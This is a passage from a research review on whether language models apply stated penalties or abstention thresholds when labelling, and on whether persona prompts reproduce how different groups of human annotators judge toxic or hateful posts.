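A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, so the model should abstain on every post whose chance of being toxic is between 25% and 75%. A penalty of 100 gives a threshold of 0.99. With two labels, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a penalty of 1 or less never justifies abstaining.

Both formulas need an accurate *p*. A model can lose points because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges correctly and then ignores the threshold. The total score doesn't distinguish these failures.

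### Whether models respond to penalties

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) varied the points for right and wrong answers on four-option questions from MedQA, MMLU and GPQA. Refusing always scored zero. The study tested two models from each of the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. In one condition on GPQA, right answers earned nothing and wrong ones lost a point, so refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

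GPT-4o averaged −3.21 points per GPQA question when told that a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight. It averaged −3.34 when it wasn't told the rule, and would have scored zero by refusing every question. The models also refused some questions under scoring rules that gave even a blind guess a positive expected score.

The models could handle the payoffs in isolation. When Wu and colleagues turned the same points into a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the always-losing bets. They seem to have difficulty combining the payoffs with a question and an estimate of confidence.

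Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained on GPQA Diamond, school arithmetic and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The basic prompt's instruction to "provide your best answer" may have discouraged abstaining, but a second prompt that told the model to abstain when it wasn't confident enough made almost no difference. Both prompts also called the model "a careful expert test-taker", so the experiment doesn't show how the scoring rule would affect a model that hadn't been given a role.

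*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) called frontier models effectively penalty-blind. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with prompts that set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and with a prompt that set no penalty. On MedQA, the models got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong, but none chose the listed option "I don't know" in 70,015 answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers every question and gets 6% wrong loses about five points per question on average.

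Their GPQA results show that "blind" is too strong for some models. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are small for a rule that requires 99% confidence to answer. In one arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply but then gave a wrong number.

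### Why a high abstention rate proves little

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows why a prompt that makes models abstain more may not be a success, even if they abstain too rarely. The main experiment uses four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. Under its scoring rule, taken from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *t*. A threshold of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer when abstaining scores 0.

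Moon stated this rule after each of 500 short factual questions, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

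At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, even though the models were supposed to be more careful at the higher threshold.

The models abstained on 91% of questions at the 0.75 threshold with the extra line. They abstained just as often under a lenient rule, and on more than half the questions with no rule at all. An evaluator who tested only the first condition might wrongly conclude that the models were following a strict rule. Establishing compliance requires comparing the models' decisions across thresholds.

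Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it didn't rise without the line either, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. The flat abstention could still be compliance by a very unconfident model, since a model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at every threshold from 0.5 upwards. Moon accepts this, but shows that such low confidence would be badly calibrated. Better estimates would have let the models answer 46% of the questions at *t* = 0.5, with 71% accuracy.

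The results without the line are harder to explain as compliance. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should decline it at every higher one. On average, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. No fixed set of beliefs would produce these reversals, although stating a threshold might change a model's beliefs.

Moon also showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt contained no question or answer, which resembles the better results that Wu and colleagues found for pure gambles. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when shown their own answers, but changing the threshold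 still hardly affected how often they abstained on real questions.

The rest of the instruction's wording affected abstention more than the threshold number did. A request to say "I don't know" when appropriate, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention, while two paraphrases of the 0.75 rule produced 35% and 10%. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and varied both the penalty and the instruction about abstaining. According to Moon's summary, the instruction changed abstention more than the size of the penalty did.

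Naming the reply doesn't always have this effect. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested never chose a listed "I don't know" option on MedQA. Some larger models do respond to the threshold. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

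### Splitting the decision into steps

Because models do better on the gamble alone, Wu and colleagues split the task into three separate calls. The model answered the question, estimated the chance that its answer was right, and then decided whether to submit it given the points. With a penalty of eight points, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05, and the average for all six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Refusing every question would still have scored better in both cases.

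Putting the same three steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve results. The models were much more likely to calculate the expected score when the steps were in separate calls. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed separate calls to make large gains.

Splitting the decision lowered scores when guessing was worthwhile. When a right answer earned eight points and a wrong answer lost one, the six models' average score on MedQA fell from 0.797 of the maximum without the rule to 0.762 with the decision split, because the models still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

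### Training with penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues applied the penalty during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn more reward. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
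| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Training with larger penalties lost many more right answers. On a set of logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every one. A copy trained with a penalty of 10 always abstained on some puzzles that the copy trained without a penalty solved more than 85% of the time.

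This method fixes the penalty during training, so changing the penalty means training a new model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid that by training one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased across the range, compared with 34 points for the copies trained with one penalty each.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* After they trained the model with several thresholds, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions it answered by 2.0 percentage points. The drop was 2.2 points in a control model whose training reward ignored the stated threshold, so linking the reward to the threshold did not visibly increase the model's response to it.

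Terven and colleagues give a right answer a reward of 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention zero. They point out that the model gets a direct signal about the threshold *t* only when some responses to a question are abstentions and others are answers. Training compares several responses to the same question, and if all of them are answers, a higher *t* lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change.

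Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should answer more questions at lower thresholds, but it answered only 17% at an untrained threshold of 0.3, compared with 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly restored the expected order, but adding the same sentence still undid the abstention.

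### Applying the threshold outside the model

The model can instead give an answer and a confidence score, with a program keeping the answer only if the score exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers kept, however the model interprets the rule.

Wang and colleagues had a program reject answers when the confidence a model stated, in words or numbers, fell below a threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but they all stayed below zero. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, at −0.004 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Its average stated confidence was only 51%, so the program presumably rejected nearly all its answers. Stated confidence is often too high, and a threshold can't correct for that.

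Moon used a different score, the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. This score needed recalibrating, using questions with known answers to convert it into the actual chance that an answer is right. The program then kept 46% of answers at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it beat the "I abstain" prompt for all 12 checkpoints, but at 0.75 the average difference was too small to be conclusive.

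The conversion has to be calibrated on questions similar to the ones the program will answer. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes more obscure facts, the program at *t* = 0.75 scored worse than always abstaining. Calibration also needs enough labelled questions. For OLMo 3 7B at the same threshold, the program beat always abstaining when calibrated on 200 questions but not on 100.

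Terven and colleagues trained a separate version of their model to judge the original's answers. On TriviaQA, this selector kept 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while a recalibrated "True" score kept 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On NQ-Open, the selector still did worse than always abstaining.

When errors are penalized heavily, training a model for a particular penalty can work better than filtering its answers with a confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained to state its confidence, and kept that model's answers only when its confidence was above the threshold matching the penalty. At a penalty of 10, both were wrong on fewer than 3% of problems, but their model got 62.9% right and the filtered one got 42.7%.

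### What carries over to labels

Most of this evidence comes from question answering, where the model must find an answer as well as judge it. Two studies suggest that models still find scoring rules hard to apply in classification, where choosing from a short list might have made it easier.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how four Qwen and Llama models label 768 patients as high or low risk for diabetes. The prompts used 11 ratios between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, in three phrasings. The log odds of "high" should rise as misses become more costly and fall as false alarms do. They moved in the right direction for both errors, and kept the ratios in the right order, in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. In most cases, a larger number moved the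 log odds the same way whether it described misses or false alarms.

Liu and colleagues could rank patients by risk from the models' internal activity about as well as conventional classifiers do, with an AUC of about 0.83, so the models had the information they needed about the patients. Their internal activity also represented the costs, but the costs didn't reliably move the label threshold as they should have.

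Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) tried a vaguer instruction in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, saying that one kind of wrong guess had worse consequences but giving no ratio. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model judged whether sentences were grammatical and whether abstracts supported clinical claims. Warning GPT-4o mini against wrongly rejecting grammatical sentences raised its recall from 87.7% to 92.9% and lowered its precision from 91.4% to 86.9%. The same kind of warning changed none of GPT-4o mini's reported scores on the clinical claims. The opposite warning, meant to raise precision, never raised it by more than one point and lowered it by 11 points for Llama on grammar.

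Telling a model how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may therefore change its labels, but the stated ratio is a poor guide to how many will change or in which direction. A team can check whether its own model applies the ratio without knowing the correct labels. Any post that the model flags when a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm should still be flagged when a miss counts ten times as much. If many posts lose their flag, more than when the same prompt is run twice, the model isn't applying the rule.

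Applying the threshold outside the model should suit classification well, because the log odds of "Yes" give a score for each post. Once these log odds are recalibrated on labelled posts, a program can flag every post that scores above −1.39, the threshold for four-to-one costs. The failed transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA suggests that the calibration should be repeated when the mix of posts changes.

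For models that don't return token probabilities, Yoon and colleagues offer a slower way to get scores. The model repeatedly compares two items and picks the one more likely to belong to the class, and a chess-style rating system turns the wins and losses into a ranking. The user then chooses a cut-off in the ranking. With the best cut-off, GPT-4o mini's F1 (which combines precision and recall) on clinical claims rose from 0.701 to 0.753. That gain is somewhat overstated because they chose the cut-off using the test labels. The rankings took 10 to 20 rounds to settle, and each round needs about as much computation as labelling the whole data set once.

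## Viewpoint roles and labels on which people disagree

A viewpoint role changes whose judgement the model should predict, so personas are a tempting substitute for human annotators. Recruiting several hundred people with varied backgrounds is slow and expensive, while a prompt can describe each of them in a sentence.

The substitution makes sense only if groups of people label posts differently, the model has learned how they differ, and a short description is enough to make it apply that knowledge to a particular post.

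### How far disagreement follows group lines

Annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, but usually not by much. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten data sets that record each annotator's ratings and characteristics such as age and gender, and sometimes attitudes or media habits. For each data set, they fitted a regression that splits the variation in ratings into a part due to the post, a part due to the annotator's recorded characteristics, and a remainder.

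| Ratings | Annotator's characteristics | Post | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of Twitter, Reddit and 4chan posts | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Irony of Twitter and Reddit posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of Twitter posts | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |

Across all ten data sets, people's characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their labels, compared with 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election. A persona built from age, gender and politics therefore gives a model much less information about whether someone would call a tweet rude than about how they voted.

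But these percentages probably understate the differences between groups, because the regression gives each characteristic a single effect across all posts. *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) describes an earlier human study in which conservative annotators were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African-American English as toxic. In a data set with both kinds of post, those tendencies would partly cancel, so the estimated effect of politics would be small. The regression also ignores combinations of characteristics, which is why Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline.

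### What demographic personas add

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, ran a large early test of demographic personas. They gave 17 models, all now long obsolete, 1,000 texts from each of seven data sets on toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment, and asked how a person of a stated gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would label each text. For each text, they used five profiles and took the majority answer as the model's label.

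Among the two best models, the largest gain from personas was 8 percentage points, for OPT-IML (30 billion parameters) on sentiment, from 27% to 35%. InstructGPT gained 3 points on the same task. On stance, which means deciding which side a text takes, personas lowered both models' accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

The gains probably didn't come from simulating the annotators' viewpoints. Five of the seven data sets had no information about their annotators, so Beck and colleagues used profiles of annotators from a different data set. OPT-IML still gained 6 points on one of these five and 5 on another. These profiles didn't describe the people who supplied the labels, so something else must have helped. One possible cause is the voting, since the persona condition combined five answers and the neutral prompt had only one. A fairer baseline would take the majority answer from five rewordings of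 the prompt without a profile.

Two data sets had real profiles, so Beck and colleagues could also ask the models to predict each annotator's answers. The profiles raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but the best result was only 45%.

The labels changed far more than the accuracy did. In extreme cases, adding profiles changed over 80% of a model's labels, but models whose labels changed more did not improve more. No text's label changed in every model. Much of this instability had little to do with the profiles. Paraphrasing the instruction changed 24% of OPT-IML's sentiment labels without profiles and 35% with them. On the toxicity data, switching the profile from female to male only slightly changed the overall mix of labels, much less than switching from one model to the other did.

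Hu and Collier also had models predict individual ratings, using 600 examples from each of four data sets. Averaged over six large models, personas improved predictions by a statistically significant amount on at least one measure in every data set, but the improvements were small and uneven. With personas, GPT-4, the strongest model, got slightly worse on both toxicity data sets and better at predicting irony.

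The largest improvement, on one of the toxicity sets, is the least convincing. Llama-2-70b's predictions explained 17% of the variation in ratings without personas and 40% with them, but annotators' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in that sample. Even if the regression missed some combinations of characteristics, information about the annotators probably doesn't explain most of the 23-point gain. Llama-2-70b had no instruction tuning, so the longer prompt may instead have helped it use the rating scale.

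Personas helped most with posts on which annotators disagreed often but mildly, for example with toxicity ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. A persona can nudge a prediction by one step, but it rarely moves one from 0 to 4, as it would have to for a post that some people find harmless and others extremely toxic. Those sharply divided posts are the ones for which a stand-in annotator would be most valuable. (Personas did much better on survey questions whose answers people's characteristics predict well.)

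### Political personas as content moderators

Political viewpoints might matter more than age or education, especially for posts about politics. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six open models, three for text and three for images with text.

Civelli and colleagues started with 200,000 one-line character descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection written by language models. Each of the six models answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in the role of each character. The test places the answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, they then picked 100 personas from each quadrant, using a score weighted 60% on distance from the centre and 40% on closeness to the quadrant's diagonal. For a separate experiment on political hate speech,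 they took the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

In this study, a persona's political position therefore comes from the model's answers and may not be apparent from the persona's description. The libertarian-left examples include a student who organises protests, but also a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

The models labelled whether each of 10,000 social media posts was hate speech, or whether each of 458 memes was hateful. Persona accuracy in the table is the average over all four quadrants, and the last two columns give the share of items that personas from two opposite quadrants flagged.

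| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, personas | Flagged, authoritarian right | Flagged, libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (posts) | 77.4% | 78.7% | 28.9% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (posts) | 78.0% | 78.3% | 31.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (posts) | 80.8% | 81.3% | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| Idefics3-8B (memes) | 61.6% | 61.2% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (memes) | 63.8% | 57.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
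| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (memes) | 72.1% | 71.0% | 48.6% | 53.2% |

Adding a persona to the prompt hardly changed accuracy in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which almost stopped flagging memes and caught only 5% to 9% of the hateful ones. Civelli and colleagues nevertheless call the changes negligible for all the models.

The libertarian-left personas flagged the most content in five of the six models. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between them and the authoritarian-right personas was 5.2 percentage points, or about 520 of the 10,000 posts. Civelli and colleagues also describe libertarian personas in general as quicker to flag, but this claim is less well supported because the libertarian-right personas flagged the fewest memes of any quadrant in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

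The published rates also allow a rough estimate of whether the personas moved the label threshold or changed discriminability (*d′*). From the authoritarian-right to the libertarian-left personas, Llama-3.1-8B's criterion falls from 0.22 to 0.13 while *d′* barely changes (1.41 to 1.42), so the difference is almost entirely a lower threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, the criterion falls from 0.11 to −0.13 and *d′* rises from 1.49 to 1.69, so the libertarian-left personas flagged more posts as hateful and also agreed better with the data set about which posts were hateful. These estimates use averages over 100 personas and assume the equal-width bell curves that Cacioli found unrealistic on factual questions.

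#### Attacks on one's own side

Personas with different politics can differ in how readily they flag posts in general. The experiment on political hate speech tested for a stronger difference, in which personas treat attacks on their own side as worse than attacks on the other. It used 688 Reddit posts aimed at political groups, all labelled hateful by the original annotators. The table shows the share of posts that left-wing and right-wing personas flagged, in that order.

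| Target of the post | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 54% / 37% | 70% / 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% / 42% | 48% / 35% | 61% / 41% |
| Right-wingers | 57% / 43% | 44% / 50% | 63% / 76% |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 45% / 51% | 56% / 68% |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing ones, whoever the target was. In the two larger models, each side flagged more of the attacks on its own camp than the other side did. The same pattern held for the remaining targets (communists, Democrats and conservatives).

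Civelli and colleagues conclude that the larger models defend their persona's side and play down harm to its opponents. The data support a partisan difference, but the results include no neutral prompt for these posts, so they don't show whether the personas made the models stricter about attacks on their own side or more lenient about attacks on their opponents. If Llama-3.1-70B without a persona would flag 76% of the attacks on right-wingers, then the left-wing personas made it more lenient. If it would flag 63%, the right-wing personas made it stricter. Every post in the set counts as hateful, so the experiment also doesn't measure how often a persona wrongly flags harmless criticism of its own side.

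The prompt instructed the model to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content". A model that did this should show some partisan bias, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a prompt mentions a political identity in passing.

On these political posts, average kappa between Llama-3.1-70B's personas was 0.58 for those on the same side and 0.41 for those on opposite sides. On the general hate speech posts, the corresponding figures for quadrants were 0.88 and 0.84, so ideology made much more difference when the content was political. Civelli and colleagues also report that 96% of the political posts drew at least one dissent among the 400 personas, but with that many personas, even rare dissent could produce such a high figure. If each persona had an independent 1% chance of departing from an otherwise unanimous label, 98%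 of posts would draw a dissent.

### Personality types and caricature

The political experiment did not compare the personas with real left-wing or right-wing people. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, did collect human labels, though for personality types. They used the Myers–Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or traits, such as Thinking or Feeling. They acknowledge that the scheme has limited scientific validity and treat the types as a convenient set of characters.

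In the survey, 293 students and staff at a university decided whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech. The original annotators had labelled ten as hate speech and the other ten as merely offensive. Personality types with the Feeling trait tended to flag more tweets as hate speech. ESFP (extraverted, sensing, feeling, perceiving) flagged the most, at 67.5%, while three types, including one Feeling type, flagged less than half. There were only about 18 people per type on average, so the percentages for individual types are unreliable.

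Yuan and colleagues then gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the name and official description of each type. On 20,620 tweets from the data set behind the survey, Qwen2.5-7B gave different labels as an ESFP and as an ENFP 63% of the time, though the types differ in only one trait. Its log odds favoured "Yes" for every tweet as an ESFP, so as an ENFP it must have answered "No" for that 63% and flagged only the other 37%. In the survey, both types were among those that flagged the most, at 67.5% and just over 60%.

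The ESFP persona made the model flag every tweet, so its final labels no longer distinguished hate speech from other offensive language. Those labels don't reflect the judgement of an ESFP or anyone else.

The direction was also wrong. Thinking personas gave "Yes" higher scores than Feeling personas in all four models, whereas Feeling types flagged more in the survey. The score for "Yes" is an imperfect measure, because a persona might also raise the score for "No". But a second result also suggests that Thinking personas flag more. On a set of posts that annotators from five countries had unanimously called hate speech, Qwen and Llama missed the fewest with personas that were both Thinking and Judging, such as ENTJ and ISTJ.

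Yuan and colleagues suggest that stereotypical words in the description influence the model's labels. "Caring", for instance, might lead a model to judge a controversial post more leniently, even if caring people are quicker to object to it. They don't test this, but one could do so by giving the model only the four letters, or a description that people of the type wrote about themselves, and checking whether the labels move closer to the survey responses.

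Hu and Collier raise a related concern, that models treat a group as a monolith. Even a stereotype that is accurate on average hides disagreement within the group. If 60% of a group would flag a post and the model flags it on every run with that persona, the labels match the majority but leave out the 40% who disagree. Someone using personas to measure disagreement would then find too little of it within groups and too much between them.

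### Many personas instead of one

Using many varied personas might avoid depending on any single caricature. Fröhling and colleagues drew 1,000 personas at random from PersonaHub and had two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, label 571 posts as toxic or not under each persona. For comparison, they ran the same models 1,000 times with no persona, so that only random sampling could change the labels.

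Agreement with the human majority label varied much more across personas than across plain reruns. When Fröhling and colleagues ran 30 personas with low, middling and high agreement another 30 times each, their ranking by agreement was almost the same.

This may not be diversity of opinion. The measure is how closely each persona's labels match the majority, and a persona can depart from the majority by holding a different view or by labelling badly. A typical persona is a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who enjoys Sunday barbecues, and those details give little indication of what the retiree finds toxic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that names and favourite colours also have significant effects on accuracy, so a stable effect needn't be meaningful. The personas that matched the human majority relatively well differed between the two models. They were sceptical and critical in Qwen,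 but appreciative and interested in things in Mistral.

Pooling the personas didn't help either. Fröhling and colleagues formed ten crowds of 100 personas and took majority votes in each, adding one persona at a time. The vote became more stable as the crowd grew, but no closer to the human majority. Human crowds often improve with size because their members' errors are partly independent, but personas in one model share the same training and probably many of the same errors.

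Fröhling and colleagues found some sign that the labels language models give reflect real knowledge about groups. They inserted the word "black" or "conservative" into neutral persona descriptions, such as that of a hotel receptionist who hates fake news, and had language models rate posts from 1 to 5 as these personas.

| Average toxicity rating | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|
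| African-American English, Qwen | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African-American English, Mistral | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Anti-Black posts, Qwen | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black posts, Mistral | 4.51 | 4.58 |

Human studies suggest that Black personas should give lower ratings in the top two rows and higher ones in the bottom two. Three rows fit this pattern, but the differences are tiny, and only Qwen's shifts on anti-Black posts were statistically significant. The averages hide some large gaps. Qwen's Black personas rated one friendly greeting that uses a reclaimed slur 2.31 points lower than its conservative personas did. Apparently, the model had learned that the word can be friendly between Black speakers, and the persona led it to use that information. Fröhling and colleagues picked this example because it had the largest gap, so it shows a persona's effect at its strongest.

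### Strict and lenient graders

The instruction "You are a strict grader" changes the grading standard, even though it is worded like a viewpoint role. It doesn't refer to any group whose labels could confirm the model's.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested six grader roles on five small models. The models judged whether a student's answer matched a reference answer, in 64,824 cases per condition. The strict role was a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalises vagueness and missing steps, and the lenient role was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. The models either gave a one-word verdict or reasoned first.

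| Grader | No role | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, with reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, one word | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, one word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

The lenient role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10 percentage points. A grader that marked every answer correct would score roughly 70%, so the role removed more than half of the model's advantage over that baseline. Laddha and colleagues think the lenient role made Llama accept wrong answers that showed a reasonable attempt, and that the strict role made Phi-4-mini reject right ones. Both explanations are plausible, but accuracy alone can't confirm them, and the researchers don't report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

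Qwen3-4B improved with all six roles, including both the strict and the lenient one, so a shift toward stricter or more lenient standards doesn't easily explain the improvement. Any added system prompt may have helped it.

Laddha and colleagues treat the roles as attacks and praise the models that resisted them. They are right for this task, because the prompt already said to compare only the final answers and ignore the reasoning. That ruled out partial credit, so a model that changed its verdict was wrongly following the role over that instruction. But if the same roles were given to a model that decides whether essays are good enough to pass, there would be no reference answer, and a lenient examiner should pass more essays than a strict one. Qwen3-14B, whose verdicts barely changed with the role, would then be failing to follow instructions.

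Someone who wants a lenient grader can state the rule in the prompt, for example "accept the answer if the method is right but there is a small arithmetic mistake". People can then check each verdict against that rule, which they can't do if the prompt only gives the model a role such as "supportive teacher".

### Does disagreement gather on ambiguous texts?

A persona can change labels on contested posts without representing anyone's view. If the posts people disagree on are also borderline cases for the model, almost any change to the prompt will flip their labels first.

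Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide good evidence that models' labels do vary on the texts people disagree about. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three of them and thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts from the same written instructions. They also recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts each.

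Models agreed less with the human coders on tasks where the coders agreed less with each other. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. On the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

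The same held for individual texts. For each text, Nakamura and colleagues calculated how evenly the models split:

split = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of models answering "yes". The result is 0 if all 13 agree, 0.26 if two dissent, and 0.5 for an even division. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they weren't. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on the texts that divided the coders. Crowd workers split more on those texts too, although they agreed with the coders much less than the models did.

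Older experiments found hardly any such pattern. Beck and colleagues report a correlation of 0.07 between disagreement among annotators and disagreement among a model's answers under different personas. Salinas and Morstatter found weak correlations, some positive and some negative, with their tipping prompts. The models in those experiments were much weaker, and their labels often changed with irrelevant differences in wording. The human labels may also have been noisy, because some disagreement among crowd workers comes from carelessness, which doesn't make a text harder for a model to label.

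Some of the disagreement that Nakamura and colleagues measured came from vague instructions. For one task, they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more, although two older 7-billion-parameter models got worse. Giving the model a role added little to agreement compared with explicit rules.

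This kind of ambiguity is different from a disagreement between viewpoints. The three coders were doctoral students at the same university, so when they disagreed about a text, the text or the rule was probably ambiguous. A clearer rule helps in those cases, but it may not help with a clear post that supporters of a bill find offensive and opponents find funny. A persona can help only with disagreements between viewpoints, but it will also change labels where the text or the rule is ambiguous.

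### Useful diversity or hidden bias

The same shift in labels, even on the same 520 posts, could be seen as a benefit or a defect. Fröhling and colleagues welcome the variety that personas produce, because a single majority label hides minority views. Civelli and colleagues see the persona as a way for partisan judgement to enter a moderation system that is presented as neutral.

Part of this dispute is factual, and the right data could settle it. Those data must include labels from members of the group in question on the same posts that the persona labels. The persona's labels should match that group's labels better than the neutral prompt's labels do, and better than they match a rival group's.

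Even this comparison can mislead if one group flags more posts than the other. Suppose that, of 100 contested posts, supporters of a bill would flag 60, and that the model flags 40 with the neutral prompt and 60 with a supporter persona. The persona may agree better with supporters only because it flags about as often as they do. To check, a researcher can rank the posts by the log odds of a flag under the neutral prompt and flag the top 60. If those labels match the supporters on 70% of posts and the persona also matches them on 70%, the persona has only lowered the threshold for flagging. If the persona matches them on 85%, it has picked out the posts that supporters in particular object to.

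Several members of the group should label each post, to show whether posts that split the group also split repeated runs of the persona, or varied personas from the group. If 60% of members would flag a post but the persona flags it every time, the persona presents the group as the monolith that Hu and Collier describe. The set should also include harmless posts about the group, because a persona that flags all criticism of its own side would get a perfect score on a collection like the 688 Reddit posts. Testing personas with irrelevant details, and plain rewordings, would show how many of the flips any change of text would have caused.

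Each of these experiments is incomplete. Hu and Collier, like Beck and colleagues, compared the labels a model gave under a persona with labels from the people that persona described, but did not test irrelevant personas. Yuan and colleagues surveyed real people on only 20 tweets, and Civelli and colleagues had no labels grouped by the annotators' politics.

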